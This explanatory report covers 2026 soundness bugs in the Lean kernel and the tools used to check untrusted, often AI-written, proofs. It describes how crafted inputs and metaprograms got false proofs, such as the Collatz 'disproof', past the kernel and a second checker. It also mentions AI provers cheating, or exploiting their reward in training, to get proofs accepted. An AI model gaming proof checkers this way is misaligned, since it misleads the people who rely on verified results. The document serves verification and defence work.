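| The kernel skipped an argument in a nested inductive type | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2, 28 July | Current nanoda rejects the proof, a week-old version accepted it, lean4lean shares the fault |
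| Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | 4.33.1, 21 August | Nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| A program could read data out of a proof | Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1, 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof, lean4lean probably would not |
| A memory counter could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1, 21 August | Nanoda unaffected |

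Hulin's fault involves *free variables*, placeholders that Lean uses while building a proof, such as the n in "let n be any number". A free variable has meaning only inside the argument that introduces it, so a finished definition must not contain one. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* definitions, whose values are hidden from later proofs.

To exploit this bug, an attacker needs a *metaprogram* that runs in the same process as the kernel. Metaprograms are Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file, and they include tactics and many harmless extensions of Lean's notation. Lean (2026) points out in the notes for version 4.32.1 that a hostile metaprogram running there already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug opened no new line of attack.

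### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and, when it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof, with no placeholders, that the conjecture is false. Since the conjecture is open, nobody could tell from the statement alone that something was wrong. That became certain on 28 July, when Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. These dates come from the developers' account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day, but by then the false proof had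 been public for three days.

The fault was in how the kernel handles inductive types. An *inductive type* is one that a user defines by listing the ways to build its members. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of trees", then checks the auxiliary type.

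Some container types have a *phantom* parameter, one that none of their contents mention. This parameter disappears when the kernel generates the auxiliary type. Because the kernel checked only the auxiliary type, an invalid expression in the phantom position could go undetected and lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's front end checks that position and would have rejected the definition in an ordinary source file, but Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to pass the definition straight to the kernel.

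Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for 4.32.2 that Comparator did not protect against the error this time, because the malformed definition survives when the proof moves to another process. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did inspect the phantom position but had its own bug in checking *projections*, expressions that take one component out of a structure. That version happened to accept the nonsense expression in Kumar's proof. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

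So the proof needed unrelated faults in two programs, which is roughly what one would hope for from a second checker. But the faults became known within about a week of each other. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find this kind of bug. If he is right, a determined user with a good model may be able to search two checkers for bugs almost as easily as one.

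Kumar seems to have known that his Collatz disproof was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum by two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has its own correctness proof. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude.

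The developers then went through the neighbouring code. For version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code, some repairs and some extra precautions. Besides the Collatz fault, one other soundness bug on the list affected users of comparator. The kernel had failed to recognise some complicated type descriptions that could turn out to describe propositions. Anyone who writes a Lean kernel can now check it for the Collatz fault with a public test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* contains a definition with a malformed argument in the phantom position, and a correct kernel must reject it.

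### The faults that OpenAI reported

The release notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, attribute the discovery of the remaining three to adversarial testing with AI (Lean, 2026). The fixes had already shipped in patch release 4.33.1. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten a project that compiles only its own ordinary code.

To check a proof, the kernel often has to decide by computation whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It can therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c.

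To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had confirmed a = b and b = c, all three were in the same group, and the result of checking a = c changed from no to yes. The new result was correct, but it meant that the same check could give two different results while the kernel processed a single definition. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a faulty *recursor*, the function that provides induction for a new type. The recursor's computation rule didn't match its type, which was enough to derive `False`. The kernel now stores results only for the exact pairs it has compared.

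Another fault bypassed Lean's rule against reading data out of proofs. Lean needs this rule because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If one proof of P carried the number 0 and another carried 1, reading those numbers out would give 0 = 1. To enforce the rule, the kernel checks whether an expression is a proposition before it allows data to be read out. When that computation got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it, and so did not apply the rule.

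Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. It is a separate program in a different language, but two programmers can still make the same mistake. After correcting the check in the official kernel, the developers found an old copy of it in the code for inductive types and had to correct that too (Lean, 2026, notes for 4.33.1).

Selsam's third report described a flaw in Lean's runtime rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count is stored in 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow. The kernel would then keep using memory that the runtime had already freed. Selsam's team used this to produce a proof of `False`, even though the kernel was applying its rules as written.

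The 4.33.1 notes also mention a related weakness that can cause errors without an attack. The kernel leaves arithmetic on very large numbers to the outside library GMP. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had been using 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 and by default rejects numbers that take up more than 128 MB. A proof that passes the kernel therefore depends on the runtime, the number library, the compiler that built them and the hardware, as well as on the small part of the kernel that contains the rules of the logic.

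Lean's notes don't date Hulin's report or Selsam's, so they give no repair time to set beside the one hour for Collatz.

### Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq's kernel had faults too. In 2026, a researcher set Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to break Rocq's checker and found seven faults in the kernel. Comparing this count with Lean's four doesn't show which system is weaker, because different people searched with different models and for different lengths of time.

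Rocq also has fast evaluators, including `vm_compute` and `native_compute`, that play a role similar to `native_decide`. *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a post on the Rocq users' forum, notes that these two have had soundness bugs. Rocq treats their results as part of the check itself, so a proof that relies on them has no extra axiom that a reader could notice.

Isabelle's record of soundness bugs goes back further. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He writes that he isn't gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and, for all he knows, someone will discover a monstrous new one tomorrow.

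A well-known case from 2015 involved circular definitions in Isabelle. The system must stop users from defining a constant in terms of itself, since a definition such as "c is true exactly when c is false" would be a contradiction. It tracked dependencies between constants but not those that ran through a type, so a constant could depend on a type whose definition depended on that constant. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu worked out which combinations of definitions are safe.

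Tjark Weber discussed the paper with Makarius, Isabelle's main developer, on a mailing list, and argued that the problem went deeper than this one bug. He wrote that proof assistants had developed in a community where "users typically act in good faith". An Isabelle file is a text that may contain proofs Isabelle can check, but it can also contain other things, so the file is not itself a machine-checked proof. In another thread, about circular reasoning that became possible because Isabelle checks proofs in parallel, Makarius says he would like to see an independently written checker for the logic in a different programming language.

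Paulson had long thought that users worried about the wrong thing. In an older thread, started by Schmalz, he wrote that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work, but had often seen unrealistic models, wrong axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties do so. The errors in benchmark statements support his view. Another participant in that thread thought that most systems in Isabelle's family, perhaps all, had at some point had trouble with delicate operations such as substitution.

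Isabelle may have an advantage here because its kernel has no built-in inductive types. A program outside the kernel constructs each one from simpler notions, and every step has to pass the kernel's basic rules, so a mistake like the one behind the Collatz proof should make the definition fail. In Lean, inductive types are part of the kernel, and both Kumar's proof and the equality exploits relied on them. Thomas, who co-wrote the LessWrong post and writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, calls them a vulnerable spot. Breitner has started building a tool that translates them into simpler forms for checking, and it catches both equality exploits.

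Most of Isabelle's known cases come from people who knew the system well and noticed something odd, so we can't judge from them how Isabelle would hold up against the kind of search that OpenAI ran on Lean.

### Whether a prover found any of them by accident

In none of these accounts did a suggester hit a kernel fault while simply trying to prove a theorem. Trail of Bits was reviewing code, Kumar built his proof to get past the checkers, and Lean's developers attribute Selsam's finds to adversarial testing. DeepSeek's model did find a fault through ordinary training, but that fault was in the front end.

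Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or whether some turned up when a model exploited its reward during training. He offers no evidence for the second possibility, but OpenAI's models would be an obvious place for it to happen, and the release notes don't describe how the testing was done.

Ordinary proof attempts should rarely trigger these faults, because a suggester that writes tactics sends everything through the front end, which would have rejected the malformed definition in the Collatz proof. The suggester would have to write a metaprogram that bypasses the front end, or build an object with billions of references, and neither is a natural step towards proving an inequality. However, a whole-proof generator that is allowed to write any Lean file can also write metaprograms. If one in many millions of samples exploited a fault this way, training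 would reinforce it, as with DeepSeek's placeholder. The string-slicing fault needed no metaprogram, only a tactic that Kimina's prover already used.

If a model exploited a kernel fault by accident, that would also be hard to notice. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that the model proved 258 of 260 lemmas from a Rocq development about the fourth busy beaver number, a quantity defined by how long very small programs can run before they stop. In 70% of cases its proof was shorter than the original. The lemmas all had human proofs already, so nobody had reason to doubt them. If a kernel fault had let through a bad proof of one of them, the lemma would still have been true and no contradiction would have appeared. Nothing suggests that this happened.

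### What the number of discoveries means

The number of faults reported in Lean's kernel over the summer doesn't show whether the kernel is fragile or public scrutiny is working. Suppose one kernel has 10 faults and a search finds each with probability 0.5, while another has 50 and the search finds each with probability 0.1. Each search finds five faults on average, leaving an average of five in the first kernel and 45 in the second. We would learn more from whether separate teams keep finding the same faults, which would suggest that few are left, or whether new reports become rare while the searching continues. A few months of data are too little to judge either.

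Kleppmann assumed a verified checker, but nobody has verified Lean's official kernel. People are working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but parts are still missing, including inductive types. Max, who also works in computer security, points out that attackers have broken systems through the physics of memory chips, which no one had thought to include in the assumptions. He sees no reason why proof checkers should be exempt. He also expects models trained on Lean proofs to cheat, because reinforcement learning has so often produced models that do.

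However, the faults so far have been narrow, requiring inputs that no mathematician would write. Developers fixed them quickly in the cases where repair times are known, and each fix came with tests or extra checks that should catch related mistakes. For example, the kernel now checks every recursor it generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

Thomas also thinks it is hard to make a false proof look normal under every kind of inspection. For example, the front end rejects the malformed Collatz definition, and trying to inspect it in the editor also produces an error. An exploit of a kernel bug has to end up as a list of expressions in an exported file, which can't run code and which experts can examine for as long as they like. He is more worried about size, because a small trick is easy to find in a small proof but harder to find among the hundred million lines a model can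 write.

Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their post, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and that experienced Lean users who discuss it will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Either a kernel bug or a misleading statement would count. Both expect more soundness bugs and disagree only about how long an expert would be fooled.

For people who compile their own projects, or use a suggester that writes only ordinary tactics, these faults hardly change the odds that an accepted theorem is true. A misstated theorem is still a much more likely problem. For people who pay bounties for proofs, or train models on whatever the kernel accepts, premise 4 held in 2026 only until someone found the next exploit, and old versions of Lean and nanoda are now a known risk.

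## How an untrusted proof is checked, and how far the check can be trusted

Lean users have several tools for checking a proof from a stranger or a model, and seem to have built most of them after someone found a way to cheat. Niels Voss gives their history in the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). He believes a 2023 proof of `False` that didn't show up in the axiom list inspired lean4checker. A 2024 exploit in an online proof arena may have led GasStationManager to write SafeVerify. DeepSeek's invalid proofs may have prompted the official tool, Comparator, which followed in 2025.

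### One false theorem and six checks

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that shows what each check adds. The file appears to prove 1 + 0 = 0, but the line before the theorem makes Lean read "+" between natural numbers as multiplication. The kernel therefore checks the statement 1 · 0 = 0, which is true.

The recipient first compiles the file, preferably in a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can read and change. Voss replied to Rute that a hostile metaprogram in the file could alter the Lean installation so that it always accepts certain proofs. According to Lean's manual, any later check on a compromised machine is meaningless. Compiling catches errors and unfinished goals, but Rute's file has neither.

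Next, the recipient lists the axioms the proof uses. The list would reveal a placeholder, an invented axiom or a reliance on compiled code, but it would not flag a proof of 1 · 0 = 0, which needs none of these. Rute also thinks the command that lists axioms is a weak basis for trust, because it belongs to Lean's user interface and could have bugs.

Next, lean4checker reads the compiled files from the build and runs their declarations through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a faulty tactic or a hostile metaprogram added without a kernel check. Here the kernel accepted the theorem during the build and accepts it again.

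Lean4checker also has no list of the theorems a project is supposed to contain. Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, raised this with the Equational Theories project, which worked out which algebraic laws imply which others. The project had 10,657 explicitly true implications and 586,925 explicitly false ones in Lean. Rute asked whether anyone had confirmed that all of these results reached lean4checker, though he had no particular reason to suspect an error.

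SafeVerify and Comparator catch Rute's false theorem. Both need a *challenge file*, a trusted copy of the statement that the recipient writes or gets from someone other than the submitter. In the challenge file, "+" means ordinary addition. The submitted statement looks identical as text, but in the kernel's form its "+" refers to a different operation, so the comparison fails.

A second kernel would not have helped, because any correct kernel accepts 1 · 0 = 0. A human reader would reject 1 + 0 = 0, but only because it is obviously false. Lean still prints the theorem with a "+", so if the statement were an open conjecture, someone reading the printed version could not tell that multiplication had replaced addition. It is safer to read the challenge file instead.

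| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling in a sandbox | Errors, unfinished goals, attempts to tamper with the machine | Gaps in earlier lemmas, theorems that never reached the kernel |
| Listing axioms | Placeholders, invented axioms, reliance on compiled code | Changed statements, theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Replaying with lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Missing or changed theorems, extra axioms |
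| Comparing with a challenge file | Missing or changed theorems, altered definitions, extra axioms | Errors in the challenge file, faults in the kernel |
| Running a second kernel | Faults that only one kernel has | Faults that both have, wrong statements |
| Reading the challenge file | Misformalisations, vacuous theorems | Whatever the reader overlooks |

For an honest project, the first two checks and a careful reading cover most of the risk. In *Vibe coding safety*, Buhai (2025) describes one such project, which used AI to formalise a linear-algebra theorem from his own recent paper. He made sure that the code compiled, looked for placeholders and axioms, and read the two custom definitions in the main statement, then asked the forum what else he should do to avoid fooling himself. By the manual's standards, he should treat unreviewed AI code as malicious, which means writing the statement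 in a separate file and running Comparator. This is little extra work because he has only two definitions to copy.

### What Comparator guarantees

SafeVerify requires each theorem in the challenge file to appear in the submission with the same name and the same statement, as the kernel represents it. The definitions that the statement depends on must also be identical, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms.

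Comparator makes a similar comparison but is better protected against hostile code. It builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the result to a plain data format. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported statement with the challenge, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. It avoids loading compiled Lean files, because an attacker could use a malformed one to exploit the program that reads it.

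The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* lists conditions for this guarantee. The user must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox must be secure, which means trusting the operating system and hardware too. The kernel must also be correct, but if users have Comparator run the nanoda kernel as well, only one of the two has to be correct.

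Some challenges leave a definition for the submitter to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if P does. The organiser wants P to be `True` or `False`, but a submitter can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so Lean's documentation says that a further verifier, possibly a human, must always check what the submitter filled in.

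### Counterparts in Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq has close equivalents for several of these steps. The command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms and admitted lemmas behind a theorem. A separate program, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), re-checks compiled files much as lean4checker does. It shares a lot of code with Rocq's kernel, so it can catch a theorem that bypassed the kernel but may well have the same bugs as the kernel.

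A Rocq user can also compare statements without a special tool. A trusted file defines the intended statement, then imports the submission and uses the submitted theorem as the proof of that statement. Rocq accepts this only if the theorem has that statement. The definition must come before the import because an imported file can change how Rocq reads notation.

Isabelle normally discards the details of a proof once it has built the theorem, so users have to rebuild the whole project to recheck it. A batch build rejects `sorry` unless the user has switched on an option that allows it. The command `thm_oracles` lists any *oracles* behind a theorem, which are outside procedures whose results Isabelle accepts without proof. The list includes gaps left by `sorry` but not added axioms, which the reader has to look for separately. Isabelle can also record full proof terms for an independent checker,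 but this takes considerable memory. Isabelle files may contain programs that run during the build, so a sandbox is useful here too.

### OEIS Open: a protocol for 492 conjectures

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) shows how to apply these checks to agents that have a strong incentive to cheat. The benchmark has 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a Google DeepMind team had earlier translated into Lean with a Gemini-based agent. A model solves a conjecture by proving either the statement or its negation. Each attempt is limited to $50 and 72 hours of working time.

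Every attempt runs in three separate containers, none with access to the network:

1. In the first, the agent works on its proof with a Lean installation of its own. It can tamper with that installation, but this gains it nothing because only the source text of the proof leaves the container.
2. The second holds a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof. Any code hidden in the file runs here, away from the program that decides the result.
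3. The third compiles the benchmark's own copy of the statement, receives the compiled proof and runs SafeVerify on the pair.

SafeVerify accepted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8's proofs or disproofs of 147 conjectures. Adamczewski then ran Comparator on all of the model's submissions. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had what he calls "an unusual defect". It also verified two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. These changes reduced the total to 144 solutions (147 − 5 + 2) and the score from 30% to 29%.

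The change is small compared with the one in Bodla and Yang's audit, which cut one PutnamBench total from 44 to 25. OEIS Open already excluded placeholders and extra axioms before counting, so there was little left for the second check to remove. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions. He reports the cross-check only for Opus 4.8, so the other models' scores might also change slightly.

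Both tools rely on Lean's official kernel alone unless the user also turns on nanoda in Comparator, so their agreement is no evidence against a kernel fault. Neither can check whether a Lean statement matches the conjecture in the encyclopedia. In these five cases a defect in the statement happened to make the tools disagree, but an ordinary misformalisation would pass both.

Adamczewski chose integer sequences partly because their statements need few definitions, which lowers this risk. The DeepMind team reported that people had reviewed all 44 conjectures its own system solved and found no misformalisation. If a reviewer finds no errors in n randomly chosen statements, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

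1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 44, this is 6.6%. The 44 weren't a random sample, though. A system is more likely to solve statements that someone has accidentally made easy, so finding no errors among them is more reassuring than the formula implies. But a newer model solved over a hundred more, and Adamczewski did not review those statements. He thinks at least some conjectures in the set are likely to be misformalised.

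### One kernel or several

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for having several independently written kernels. The reason, given in the June 2026 slides from Lean (2026), is that when one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, the mismatch exposes a bug that running either kernel alone would not have revealed.

Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official kernel judged all 247 proofs correctly, but nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The tests cover many known faults, so a perfect score is good evidence that a kernel doesn't have the known faults, but much weaker evidence that it has no unknown ones.

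Lean Kernel Arena has fewer independent kernels than entries, because several entries are versions of the same program, such as a kernel and its port to another language. Its page *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel, likely shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation".

The kernel and runtime faults of summer 2026 give a rough idea of how much a second kernel helps. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the false proofs in three of the four cases with a known result. This suggests that a second kernel stops a good share of exploits, but far from all. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and an attacker who knows which kernels a recipient uses can search for a proof that passes all of them.

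Checking a proof with more kernels makes an attack harder but causes more false alarms. Lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the arena's valid proofs, so requiring every kernel to accept a proof would block some valid ones. It seems better to require two or three kernels with good records and to investigate whenever they disagree. The arena also has 30 corner cases where a kernel may accept or reject, so a disagreement between two kernels there doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

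Slowness used to be a stronger objection to replaying proofs through a kernel. In May 2025 Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, told Rute that replaying everything this way suits a high-profile claim but not a training loop. Some tools are still designed for speed over security. Axiom's *verify_proof* checks a proof against a trusted statement but relies on Lean's environment behaving correctly, and its documentation recommends slower tools for untrusted code. But kernels have become much faster. In the arena, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs 63 seconds. A training run could now replay many of its accepted proofs, or at least a regular sample.

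### What the bet would show

In September 2026, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof that passes Comparator will fool experienced Lean users for 48 hours. At least two such users must examine and discuss the proof on the Lean forum. The loser gives the money to a charity the winner chooses.

Max expects more attempts to cheat as companies invest in training models on formal proof, and he thinks some will get past a cursory review by experts.

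Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks Lean's users would notice. He points out that it is hard to make a false proof look normal under every inspection, and that code that interferes with how Lean works has to use unusual commands, which a text search can often find. He admits that his analysis barely covers misleading statements on the trusted side.

The bet is a good test of how quickly experts can find a flaw once they are looking. It is weaker evidence about proofs in general, because most AI-written proofs will never have two experienced people examining them. It also can't count a flaw that nobody finds, so Thomas could win either because Lean's users caught every bad proof quickly or because they missed one.

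Some mathematicians don't want to rely on AI-written Lean at all. In *Why I don't trust Lean code from AI*, Karagila (2026) defends his refusal to read ChatGPT's Lean proof about the Partition Principle, a question in set theory. Some commenters took this refusal as a reason to disregard his other criticisms.

It is reasonable not to read the proof, since Comparator is meant to make that unnecessary, but someone still has to read the statement. The Partition Principle is an open question only without the axiom of choice, which Lean's library assumes. A Lean theorem about the question therefore has to be stated in terms of a weaker set theory, or models of one, defined inside Lean. These definitions determine what the theorem means, and a specialist like Karagila is the right person to read them.

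### A million lines of proof and a page of definitions

In July 2026 a colleague sent Kevin Buzzard a 12-page proof by GPT-5.6 Sol that answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. As Buzzard recounts in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, another model had produced 1,076 lines of Lean.

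Buzzard first looked through the file for code that might harm his computer. He then checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it matched the colleague's claim, and that the proof compiled. This took under five minutes and convinced him. For a theorem from an unknown source, he should also have listed the axioms and used a challenge file. He would still have avoided the largest task, working out what the terms in the statement meant, because Mathlib's reviewers had already examined their definitions.

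The same approach works for much longer proofs. A few weeks earlier, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had used Sol to formalise OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while Buzzard puts Mathlib at 2.3 million lines after nine years. Buzzard ran Sol's code in a sandbox and found that it proved some very hard theorems in number theory, though he calls the code sometimes horrible and sometimes decent.

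Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is longer still. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, agents wrote it in 11 days, and its 13 million lines include about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to the proof files. Reading every line at five seconds each would take about nine years of full-time work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, so a reader needs to know only addition and powers to understand the statement.

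How much a reader has to review therefore depends on the definitions the statement uses, directly or indirectly, rather than on the length of the proof. For example, the project *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* uses Comparator to check a related result on the unit distance problem, and tells readers to audit only the challenge file. This short file imports only Mathlib, defines the number of unit-distance pairs and states the theorem.

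Readers still need to compare that statement with what they have heard about the result. The project's theorem is that for every C > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit-distance pairs. OpenAI's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0, which is stronger because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Both refute Erdős's conjecture, so a headline about Lean confirming a counterexample could refer to either.

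Review becomes hard when the statement needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. In the translation of CompCert, for example, the main theorem is that the compiled program behaves like the source program, so its meaning depends on the definitions of two whole programming languages. Mathematics has such cases too. Joseph Myers noted in December 2025 that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting material not yet in Mathlib. In February 2026, users discussed how well AI can write difficult definitions in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive. Buzzard suggested connected reductive groups, a central notion in modern algebra, and another user had Claude Code write a formalisation.

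A large development also contains many intermediate theorems that others might want to reuse. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to read, but someone who wants a lemma from the middle of the proof has to review every definition in the lemma's statement. If a definition is wrong but the theorems about it are still strong enough to finish the argument, the final result is valid even though the lemma is misleading. Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

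*Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of a book on Lean's kernel, warns that a kernel doesn't protect against declarations that are logically sound but meant to fool a person. For example, an attacker could redefine a concept deep in a long chain of definitions, where a referee is unlikely to look. Comparator prevents this if the definition is in the challenge file or in Mathlib, but not if the recipient copied it from the submission.

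Reviewers can test a definition by proving facts that should follow from it. Myers wants new definitions in Mathlib to come with enough lemmas of this kind to show that they mean what they should, and he distinguishes these from lemmas that make a definition convenient to use. A single test may not be enough, since even a wrong definition of addition can satisfy n + 0 = n. A person should choose the tests before seeing the definition, because a model that gets a concept wrong in the definition may repeat the mistake in its tests. Max and Thomas would treat new definitions as suspiciously as new axioms, which is sensible when a model has written both the definitions and the proofs.

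### What a robustness report should contain

A headline such as "the model proved 90% of the problems" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a prover. A sound report would include the following:

- The exact versions of the proof assistant, its library, the checker and any second kernel. DeepSeek's hidden gaps depended on one version of Lean, and nanoda's verdict on the Collatz proof depended on a week's difference.
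- The permitted axioms, and whether proofs may rely on compiled code.
- The number of attempts per problem and the limits on time and money, with the success rate for a single attempt as well as pass@k. For an agent, the number of turns is also useful.
- The number of equivalent rewrites tested, how the team certified that they were equivalent, and the results for the original and rewritten statements separately. Otherwise a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the wording of a public benchmark.
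- The count of successes before and after each check, including valid proofs that a checker rejected because of a time or memory limit.
- The number of formal statements that a person compared with the informal problem, how they chose them, and how many were wrong. If they find no errors in 100 randomly chosen statements, up to 3% could still be faulty.

Audited counts are especially important for comparing models, because Bodla and Yang's audit reversed the ranking of two provers. The raw files are useful too, since outsiders found the DeepSeek fault by running proofs the company had published.

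OEIS Open covers much of this list. Adamczewski reports the axioms, the budgets and each of the two checkers' results separately, and has released the rejected submissions along with the accepted proofs. But the main experiment ran each model once, on one wording of each conjecture, so it doesn't measure how often a model would succeed again or how much its success depends on the wording. A small next step would be to rerun the solved conjectures with certified rewrites and have someone who knows the sequences read the 144 statements.
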